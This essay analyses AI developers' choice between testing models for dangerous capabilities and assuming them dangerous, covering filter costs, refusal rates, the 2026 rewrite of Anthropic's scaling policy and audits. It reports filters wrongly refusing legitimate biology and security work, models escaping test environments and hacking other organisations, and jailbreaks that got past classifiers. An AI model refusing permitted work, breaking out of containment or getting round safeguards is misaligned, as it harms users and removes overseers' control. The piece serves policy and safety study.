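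The controls on Anthropic's own use of its models are closer equivalents of its biology filters than a risk report is. A risk report is more like the document in which Anthropic argued in 2025 that those filters were good enough. The August report describes the controls as isolated test environments, reviews of code changes, software that blocks some actions, and monitoring that searches for bad behaviour afterwards. Anthropic thought these would probably prevent a catastrophe from the faults it knew about. It thought a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody had noticed, but it called prevention only "somewhat likely" if one did.

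The policy specifies no finding that would force the company to stop using a model internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, after several cybersecurity incidents, but did not slow development broadly. The company had no plans to release a more powerful internal model that it called Model 2. Keeping a model private protects the public from misuse, but for this threshold the main danger remains because the company can still use the model for research.

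Still, a report can reveal problems that a filter cannot, including problems with the filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the biology filters had been missing from contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models for eleven months. Outsiders learned of this lapse because Anthropic had committed to writing about its safeguards.

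How much a report constrains its author also depends on what reviewers can see and publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it redacted nothing. In November, METR saw far more evidence but could publish much less of it.

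Judging by this record, the reports constrain what Anthropic can credibly claim more than what it does. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate and the public wording in August misleadingly reassuring, but neither criticism required Anthropic to restrict a model. A stronger rule would state in advance which findings require the company to limit its own use of a model, and would let someone outside the company decide whether it had made those findings.

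## Cost and evidence compared

A capability test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the developer does. If a company would switch on its filters whatever the model scored, it doesn't need the test to decide about filters. If the filters are expensive and the company would rather leave them off, a test that could show the model is below the threshold may save more than it costs.

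### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If it has, releasing it without extra safeguards would cause an expected $500 million in harm. Safeguards cost $20 million and avert 80% of that harm. A test costs $2 million and never gives a false alarm, but it misses some crossings.

With no safeguards, the expected cost is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million. If the company assumes the model has crossed the threshold, it pays $20 million for safeguards and still faces a fifth of the expected harm, $30 million, which totals $50 million.

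The company can also test first and add safeguards only if the test finds a crossing. If the test misses a share *q* of crossings, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

2 + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × (20 + 100) + 0.3 × *q* × 500.

The middle term covers crossings that the test detects, each of which costs $20 million in safeguards and $100 million in remaining harm. The last term covers missed crossings, each of which causes the full $500 million in harm.

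| Course | Expected cost if safeguards cost $20M | Expected cost if safeguards cost $200M |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $150M | $150M |
| Assume a crossing | $50M | $230M |
| Test first, 5% of crossings missed | $43.7M | $95M |
| Test first, 20% of crossings missed | $60.8M | $104M |

With the cheaper safeguards, testing first is better than assuming the model has crossed the threshold if the test misses 5% of crossings, and worse if it misses 20%. Testing spares the company the safeguards in the 70% of cases where it doesn't need them, which saves $14 million on average, or $12 million after the price of the test. In the other 30% of cases, a missed crossing costs $380 million more than one the company had guarded against, so the two options break even at a miss rate of 12 / (0.3 × 380), or about 10.5%.

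The test that misses 20% of crossings shouldn't affect the decision. If the safeguards cost $20 million, they are worth buying whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%. That chance is still about 8% after a clear result from this test, so a sensible company would keep the safeguards anyway and would have wasted the $2 million it spent on testing. A clear result from the better test lowers the chance to about 2%, and the company could then reasonably do without the safeguards.

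If the safeguards cost $200 million, they are worth buying only when the chance of a crossing is above 50%. At a 30% chance, assuming a crossing costs $230 million, more than doing nothing. The test that misses 5% of crossings lowers the cost to $95 million, because the company pays for the safeguards only when it needs them.

The reverse is also true. If the safeguards cost less than about $2.9 million, even a perfect test would not be worth $2 million.

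### What the example leaves out

The calculation leaves out any launch delay caused by waiting for the test result. With the cheaper safeguards and the better test, testing first comes out only $6.3 million ahead, so if the delay cost more than that, it would be better to assume the model has crossed the threshold.

A company can avoid the delay by releasing the model with safeguards and removing them if the test finds no crossing. Suppose the test takes three months, and both the cost of the safeguards and the harm build up evenly over a year. If the test misses 5% of crossings, the expected cost is $45.8 million, still less than assuming a crossing for the whole year. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the company cannot recover what it spent on building the safeguards.

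The example also treats harm as a sum of money that someone could repay, which is a poor description of a pandemic. Even in money terms, raising the harm from $500 million to $50 billion would lower the break-even miss rate from 10.5% to 0.1%. No developer can show that its tests are that reliable, because nobody knows how much of a model's ability testers fail to draw out.

Finally, the example counts only the test result's value for the company's own decision. A good test could also help other developers with similar models, or show governments which cheap benchmarks predict real danger. The company pays for the whole test but receives only part of the benefit, so it will probably test less than would be best for everyone. Much of the burden of safeguards also falls on users, who lose time when a filter wrongly blocks them.

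### The computing cost of filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, the kind of filter it switched on for Claude Opus 4. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The system refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

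Those figures come from a different version than the one that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers. The more heavily tested prototype refused far more requests, so the paper does not show that a single system achieved both those figures and that robustness.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers needed. The first system checked the user's message and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to disguise requests so that each looked harmless on its own. A classifier that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

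Anthropic's researchers then added a low-compute first check called a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier that uses more compute.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
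| Message and answer checked separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Both checked together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point figure from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the new design seems to account for only a small part of the improvement.

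A safeguard's computing overhead of about 1% is no longer much of a reason to test a model instead of assuming that it is dangerous, but other safeguards remain expensive. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on hardware for screening AI traffic, notes that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour has a significant computing cost. It also notes that in a two-stage filter, attacks that the first classifier misses never reach the better one.

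### Wrongful refusals

Biologists could face a much higher refusal rate than the overall 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, because that figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about virology. If 1% of queries concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those, 5% of biology queries would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

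Researchers who use models for biology report much higher rates. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that were nearly identical except for the target, which could be an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a more tightly controlled protein, such as a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal can do more damage in automated research than in a conversation, because it stops every later step.

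Models that refused more requests were not reliably better at refusing the right ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky requests from harmless ones but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating the two and no better at catching the riskiest requests. Its users also complained, and SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false positives.

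*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar difference between two Claude models asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Much of the burden on scientists therefore seems to come from imprecise safeguards, which a developer can improve without deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

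Making filters precise takes time, though. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for better filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Retraining the filters in August cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filters continued to divert questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

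Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes a refusal from the launch. He maintains a widely used program that measures gene activity, and he asked Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The filter immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8. Patro had already used Opus models for several similar jobs, and he eventually finished the rewrite. The refusal wasted some of his preparation and denied him whatever advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 4.8, another good model, which is annoying but far less serious than losing all help.

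A user of OpenAI's tools complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that broad restrictions most hurt scientists in countries such as Brazil, where software, reagents and computing are already harder to get.

Security workers had similar complaints. When Fable 5 was released, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said that it rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post, according to Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Cisco Talos, the security research team at the network equipment company Cisco, called this friction a "safety penalty" in *The safety penalty* and advised organisations to track how often their models refuse.

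Vetting users has not solved the problem. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that even approved specialists could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that a suspected flaw may be harmless, and it is almost impossible to know without trying to exploit it. Some teams turned to open models they could run on their own computers, which also kept their discoveries private. The original developer can then no longer monitor the work.

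The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers already have open models only a few months behind the best closed ones and will avoid services that monitor them. He wants companies to offer advanced hacking abilities widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. A company could accept this argument against blocking and still treat its model as dangerous. The argument is weaker for biology, where a few answers might do lasting harm before anyone responded.

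A company that relies on filters may also have to withdraw its product if someone finds a way around them. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it. Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model write demonstrations of software flaws, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work. Anthropic restored access about two weeks later with another guardrail, which it said would reject some "benign requests", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

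These complaints are good evidence that refusals cause real problems for users, but they don't show how common those problems are, since satisfied users rarely write about their experience. They also don't show that precautionary classification is wasteful. By August 2026, Anthropic's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, so strong safeguards were probably warranted anyway. Refusals can be attributed to the precautionary assumption only when the model is actually below the threshold.

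### What testing costs

Testing ranges from a few days' work to a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million. Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold avoids some of this work, but someone then has to attack the safeguards. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the 2025 classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Attackers spent a further 1,700 hours on the version with the probe. Rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filters also required outside experts, who may be the same people a company needs for capability tests.

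Testers who try to draw out a model's full ability can create a more dangerous version than the one customers will use. They then have to keep that version from being stolen and from acting outside the test.

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards left the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began tightening its controls and accepted that this might slow its research. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with an American model, but its guardrails got in their way, so they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Hugging Face was therefore harmed by testing and hindered by safeguards in the same week.

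Other testers had similar accidents. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers Anthropic's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute also found a case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was building new network controls and live monitoring that should block a malicious agent before it does damage.

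In the invented example, if the test itself had a 1.3% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected cost of accidents would be $6.5 million. That would cancel the advantage of testing first, even with the better test.

Stricter isolation reduces the risk of accidents but can make a test less informative. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that testers cannot safely reproduce real conditions perfectly and, after these failures of containment, should not try. A model that cannot reach the internet may fail at something it could do with access, and the test would miss that the model had crossed the threshold. Testers who want fewer accidents may have to accept more missed crossings or pay for a more elaborate simulation.

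Assuming a crossing early can make testing safer, as it did when OpenAI isolated its tests of Astra in August.

### What operating safeguards reveals

A developer that runs safeguards learns things about its users that no pre-release test could show. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed because their users worked on sensitive biology and tried to hide what they were doing. These cases are evidence that some people try to use models for work that looks dangerous, which developers could otherwise only speculate about.

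This evidence is limited, though. A legitimate scientist may ask many of the same questions as someone developing a weapon, so the company counts some people who meant no harm. It also misses some attackers, because a careful one can divide a project into tasks that each look innocent. The company also cannot easily tell whether the model would have made a difference to these people.

Safeguards also have faults that appear only when people attack the whole system. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) through afterwards. More testing of the model's knowledge of biology would not have uncovered that mistake.

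The absence of a successful attack is harder to interpret. Testers found only one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four. If weaknesses turn up independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The new system is therefore probably more robust, but the figures are not enough to establish this. The preceding version had also survived the bounty programme, yet skilled attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in it.

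### What elicitation reveals

Elicitation shows how large a capability is, and sometimes which part of a harmful task it makes easier. CSIS describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Together with Active Site's laboratory trial, this suggests that 2025 models helped more with planning than with carrying out the plan. A developer could use this to decide which requests to filter most strictly.

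A company cannot learn whether its model is dangerous from a year without misuse while its filters are on. The model may be harmless, the filters may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried to misuse it. To find out which, the company has to test the model without the filters.

In the invented example, elicitation improves the estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold (30%), and running the safeguards improves the estimate of how much harm they avert (80%). Safeguards that cost $20 million are worth having at any chance above 5%, so a modest correction to the 30% would not change the decision, but a ten-point error in the 80% would change the expected cost of assuming a crossing by $15 million. If the safeguards cost $200 million, the chance of a crossing matters much more, because they are worth having only if it is above 50%.

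Some tests produce both kinds of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions with jailbreaks of the kind that had defeated the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore get a considerably weaker model than the one the developer tested. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could devise one that lowers the score less.

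Filters can also make a model's capabilities harder for outsiders to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5's filters interfered with independent tests in June 2026. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered the questions that the filters flagged, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who did not search the log could easily have credited Fable 5 with a weaker model's answers. To measure the dangerous abilities accurately, they would need a version without the filters, which they would have to contain and protect as carefully as the developer does.

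## Incentives for later models

With each new model, developers must choose again whether to test for a dangerous capability or assume the model has it, and the rule they follow affects how hard they look for such capabilities. If a company adds safeguards only when a test finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it saves the cost of the safeguards whenever the test misses a crossing.

In the invented example, the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was 30% and the safeguards cost $20 million. If the test missed a further tenth of all crossings, the company would save $0.6 million on average, while expected harm would rise by $12 million. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. If the safeguards cost $200 million instead, the company would save $6 million on average.

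The incentive matters even if the company doesn't cheat, because testers can always try another prompt, a better tool or another week of fine-tuning, and under this rule the extra effort brings the company no commercial benefit.

| When the company applies safeguards | Commercial gain from a weak test | Commercial gain from a good test |
|---|---|---|
| Only if a test finds a crossing | A cheaper test and fewer safeguards | None |
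| Unless a test rules out a crossing | A cheaper test | A chance to do without the safeguards |
| Whatever the test shows | A cheaper test | None |

Anthropic's 2024–25 policy required safeguards unless the company could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Under that rule, a perfect test in the example would save the company an average of $14 million in safeguards. But Anthropic's own executives decided whether the tests were good enough, so the company could still have gained by accepting a weak test.

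If a company assumes its model has crossed the threshold regardless of test results, it cannot save money on safeguards by testing badly. This is the main argument that precautionary classification improves incentives. The drawback is that the company also has no commercial reason to test well.

### Evidence of weak testing

In 2025, there was good reason to worry about weak tests. That June, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were under-eliciting their models and rarely explained why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI had reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three of its four biology tests, but did not explain why it still thought the model lacked dangerous abilities.

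Some of the gaps he found were large:

- On some of METR's AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.
- Outside researchers repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

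Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples show that under-elicitation can be severe, but not why it happened. Testers who were rushed, and not trying to avoid safeguards, could have produced the same results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, those for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the companies fully described its elicitation or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusion.

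Reed and colleagues also found that the format of a test can hide progress. On a set of virology questions, OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked the two models to identify every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If companies leave out such details, outsiders cannot tell a careful test from a weak one, and a company that runs a weak test risks little embarrassment.

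Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions. Anthropic's handling of Claude 4 is a partial counterexample, since the company released two models under different standards largely because of their test results.

### The policy as an internal deadline

In its announcement of the 2026 version, Anthropic defends its policy as "an internal forcing function", meaning that it made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. The company says it developed its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

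Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had earlier worked with METR on the original idea. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that defending against jailbreaks took work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems, other staff had to deal with complaints and exemption requests, and outside platforms that offered Claude had to run the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very much like the policy.

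The published report on the safeguards helped too. Staff who wanted to change the filters often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen similar effects at other companies. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) says that without a link between capabilities and safeguards, leaders tend to regard safety work as nice but separate from the real business. Once they see that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they hire more people to work on safeguards.

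Painter and Karnofsky both helped create these policies, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one. But their account fits the events of early 2025. Anthropic decided to launch its next leading model under ASL-3 before it had the test results, so a weak test could not have postponed the deadline for meeting that standard.

Karnofsky was less certain that the effort went to the right things. He did not know whether defending against jailbreaks in a few fields deserved so much work. The push for ASL-3 security focused on a handful of measures, especially limits on outgoing data, and he worried that the company had neglected many small, ordinary improvements. A deadline gets people to build safeguards, but they still need evidence about the model and its likely attackers to decide which ones to build.

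### Less reason to find out

Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to learn how dangerous the model is. Of the companies that made precautionary classifications in biology in 2025, only Google DeepMind appears to have later published a conclusion about whether its model had actually crossed the threshold, and it kept similar safeguards on its next model anyway.

Anthropic's policy now treats the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. This promise gives some protection against neglect, but Anthropic decides how much effort is significant.

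Lack of interest is probably not the only reason the verdicts are missing. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial after it switched on the safeguards. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating them, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer with a stronger reason to find out might also have failed.

### Pressure at the next threshold

A developer that assumes its model has crossed one threshold still has to show that the model is below the next. Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but those for the next level were much more demanding. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to mean that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once a model reached CBRN-4 or the higher AI research threshold.

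Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. His account supports the change he wanted, but it is more believable because it also reflects badly on his employer.

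The incentive to run weak tests had returned at a safety level above ASL-3. Classifying models as ASL-3 as a precaution had removed that incentive only because Anthropic could pay for those safeguards and keep releasing models. If the required safeguards are unaffordable or do not exist, a company that assumes its model has crossed the threshold cannot release it.

The available tests may also be too easy to rule out the next threshold. Painter explained that to find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers have to give it harder tasks until it starts to fail. By February 2025, he thought almost every dangerous capability that companies tested for was becoming difficult to rule out. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that took people a full working day, and models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours.

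Companies may keep reporting a test after it stops being useful. Anthropic said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one set of laboratory questions was no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company did not repeat this warning for Claude 4.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has no higher threshold left to rule out since it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In biology, both companies still do.

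### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could apply the safeguards to its own model and then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require them too. But in biology, its models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. The laboratory trial did not settle the question either.

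Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for joint action. This may be the most serious drawback of precautionary classification. A company can act on a suspicion when it bears most of the burden itself, but a competitor or a legislature will usually want better evidence. Karnofsky had come to think that a company could be unable to show that a risk is low and still be very far from convincing people that it is high. He feared that if Anthropic slowed down alone in that position, others would think it was crying wolf.

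Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

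| Issue | Policy of 2024–25 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if a competitor goes ahead without similar protections | Explain the risks and the reasons for continuing; delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
| A model reaches the higher biological threshold | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet written | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
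| Theft of the weights by states | A company commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Future improvements | Required standards for each level | Public goals that the company may revise |

Karnofsky expects the new policy to make honest assessment easier, because an alarming conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences for the company. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its AI research threshold fits this expectation. But the company can more easily admit that it has crossed a threshold because it has promised to do less in response, so outsiders may get more candid information but weaker guarantees.

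The public goals are meant to keep up the internal pressure. Karnofsky thinks a goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still motivate people when the penalty is no longer a pause. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by 1 January 2027.

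According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties it had run between April and September. That is encouraging, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. GovAI had warned that the new arrangements still depended largely on such self-reporting, and suggested that Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its goals.

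### The charge of retreat

Many critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models far outstripped safety research. On the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it.

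Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had never wanted it to force one company to pause while others continued. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the rewrite came after a Pentagon pressure campaign, but Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. One commenter pointed out that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both had a large financial interest in the company.

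The old policy's exception for competitors only partly supports Karnofsky's reply. GovAI notes that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in 2024 to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. People who relied on the first version therefore had good reason to think the commitment was firmer than it turned out to be.

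Some outsiders disliked the change but preferred it to the alternative. GovAI thought it was better to be open about the constraints than to leave in place a commitment the company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. Painter liked the emphasis on transparent reports but warned of "frog-boiling", a gradual slide in which the company finds a reason for each step.

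Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the retreat concerned what it would do about future models. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It was evidently still willing to hold models back after dropping its old pledge. But the pause covered release, not development, and a voluntary pause is easier to end than one that a policy requires.

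### Danger labels as publicity

Another suspicion is that companies call their models dangerous to make them sound powerful. If so, precautionary classification would make it easier to exaggerate, since it requires no proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic benefits from its reputation for caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. This shows that safety practices attract people, but not that warnings about a particular model increase its sales.

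The main evidence against the charge is that caution has hurt Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions he said had been commercially costly. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer them generally until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. Amodei thought this delay had probably sacrificed much of a several-month lead. He also said rivals sometimes used the strictness of Anthropic's biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

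Amodei was defending his company, and outsiders cannot check how much business it lost. Limiting a model to a few partners may also have made it seem more desirable. Still, users' complaints about refusals are public, and a company that wanted only attention could have issued the warning without the strict filters. Karnofsky describes the opposite pressure, to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

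Exaggeration is more plausible when a dangerous-capability label does little harm to the company's business. Classifiers now need so little extra computing that a company could add a biology warning and a filter to a harmless model without losing much. Keeping a model off general sale for four months is harder to explain as publicity. Companies could make accusations of exaggeration easier to assess by stating in advance which results would lead them to remove a label. None of the three companies in Reed and colleagues' study had done this.

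### What the rules require

Regulators could prevent companies from using safeguards as a reason to stop testing, but the present rules do so only in part.

The European Union's code of practice has the most demanding rules. Under its Measure 4.2, which a commenter quoted in reply to Karnofsky, companies that sign the code may develop or release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Safeguards can help make a risk acceptable, but the code's separate testing rules call for state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps the risk of under-elicitation low and matches what realistic misusers could do. A company that assumes its model has crossed a threshold therefore still seems to have to test it seriously. It can choose its own methods, so it probably does not have to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

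California's Senate Bill 53 sets no such standard for elicitation. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and GovAI notes that they must also report on catastrophic risks every quarter. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have a framework and follow it. Under these laws, a company can apparently apply stricter safeguards instead of testing further if its framework allows it.

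As a side effect, a company takes on more legal risk when it promises more. The commenter who quoted the European code complained that Anthropic was the first company to rewrite its policy so that complying with it no longer required keeping firm commitments. But Anthropic had published a separate framework for its legal duties, so the rewrite may not have changed them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also lists internal monitoring and mentions that federal legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating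 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that adopted safeguards instead of testing further would break no law under the Accord, so the audits are the part most likely to affect how well it tests.

### What auditors could change

An audit discourages weak testing if the auditor is likely to notice it and the company would lose something as a result. In the invented example, a missed crossing saves the company $20 million. If an auditor has a one-in-four chance of discovering the mistake, weak testing is unprofitable only if discovery would cost the company more than $80 million. If the safeguards cost $200 million, that threshold rises to $800 million. Under a voluntary agreement, most of the loss would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

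The auditor also has to check how well the model was tested. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's procedures, but the review doesn't assess the substance of its decisions. A company could complete every required step and still test its model badly. Someone has to repeat the tests with better methods to discover under-elicitation, as the outside researchers did with Meta's model.

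Amodei's proposal comes closer to this. He wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He says the Accord recommends similar steps for the industry, and he has proposed that legislation cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

Such evaluators could be especially useful at a company that already assumes its model has crossed a threshold. The company has little to lose if they confirm that the model is dangerous, because it already has the safeguards in place, and they could gather evidence that the company itself no longer has much reason to gather. At the next threshold, where a finding might delay a launch, the company would have more reason to limit their access. The evaluators would need a version of the model without safeguards, enough time and computing power to test it properly, and permission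 to publish their findings. METR had these only in part when it studied the pace of Anthropic's research in 2026.
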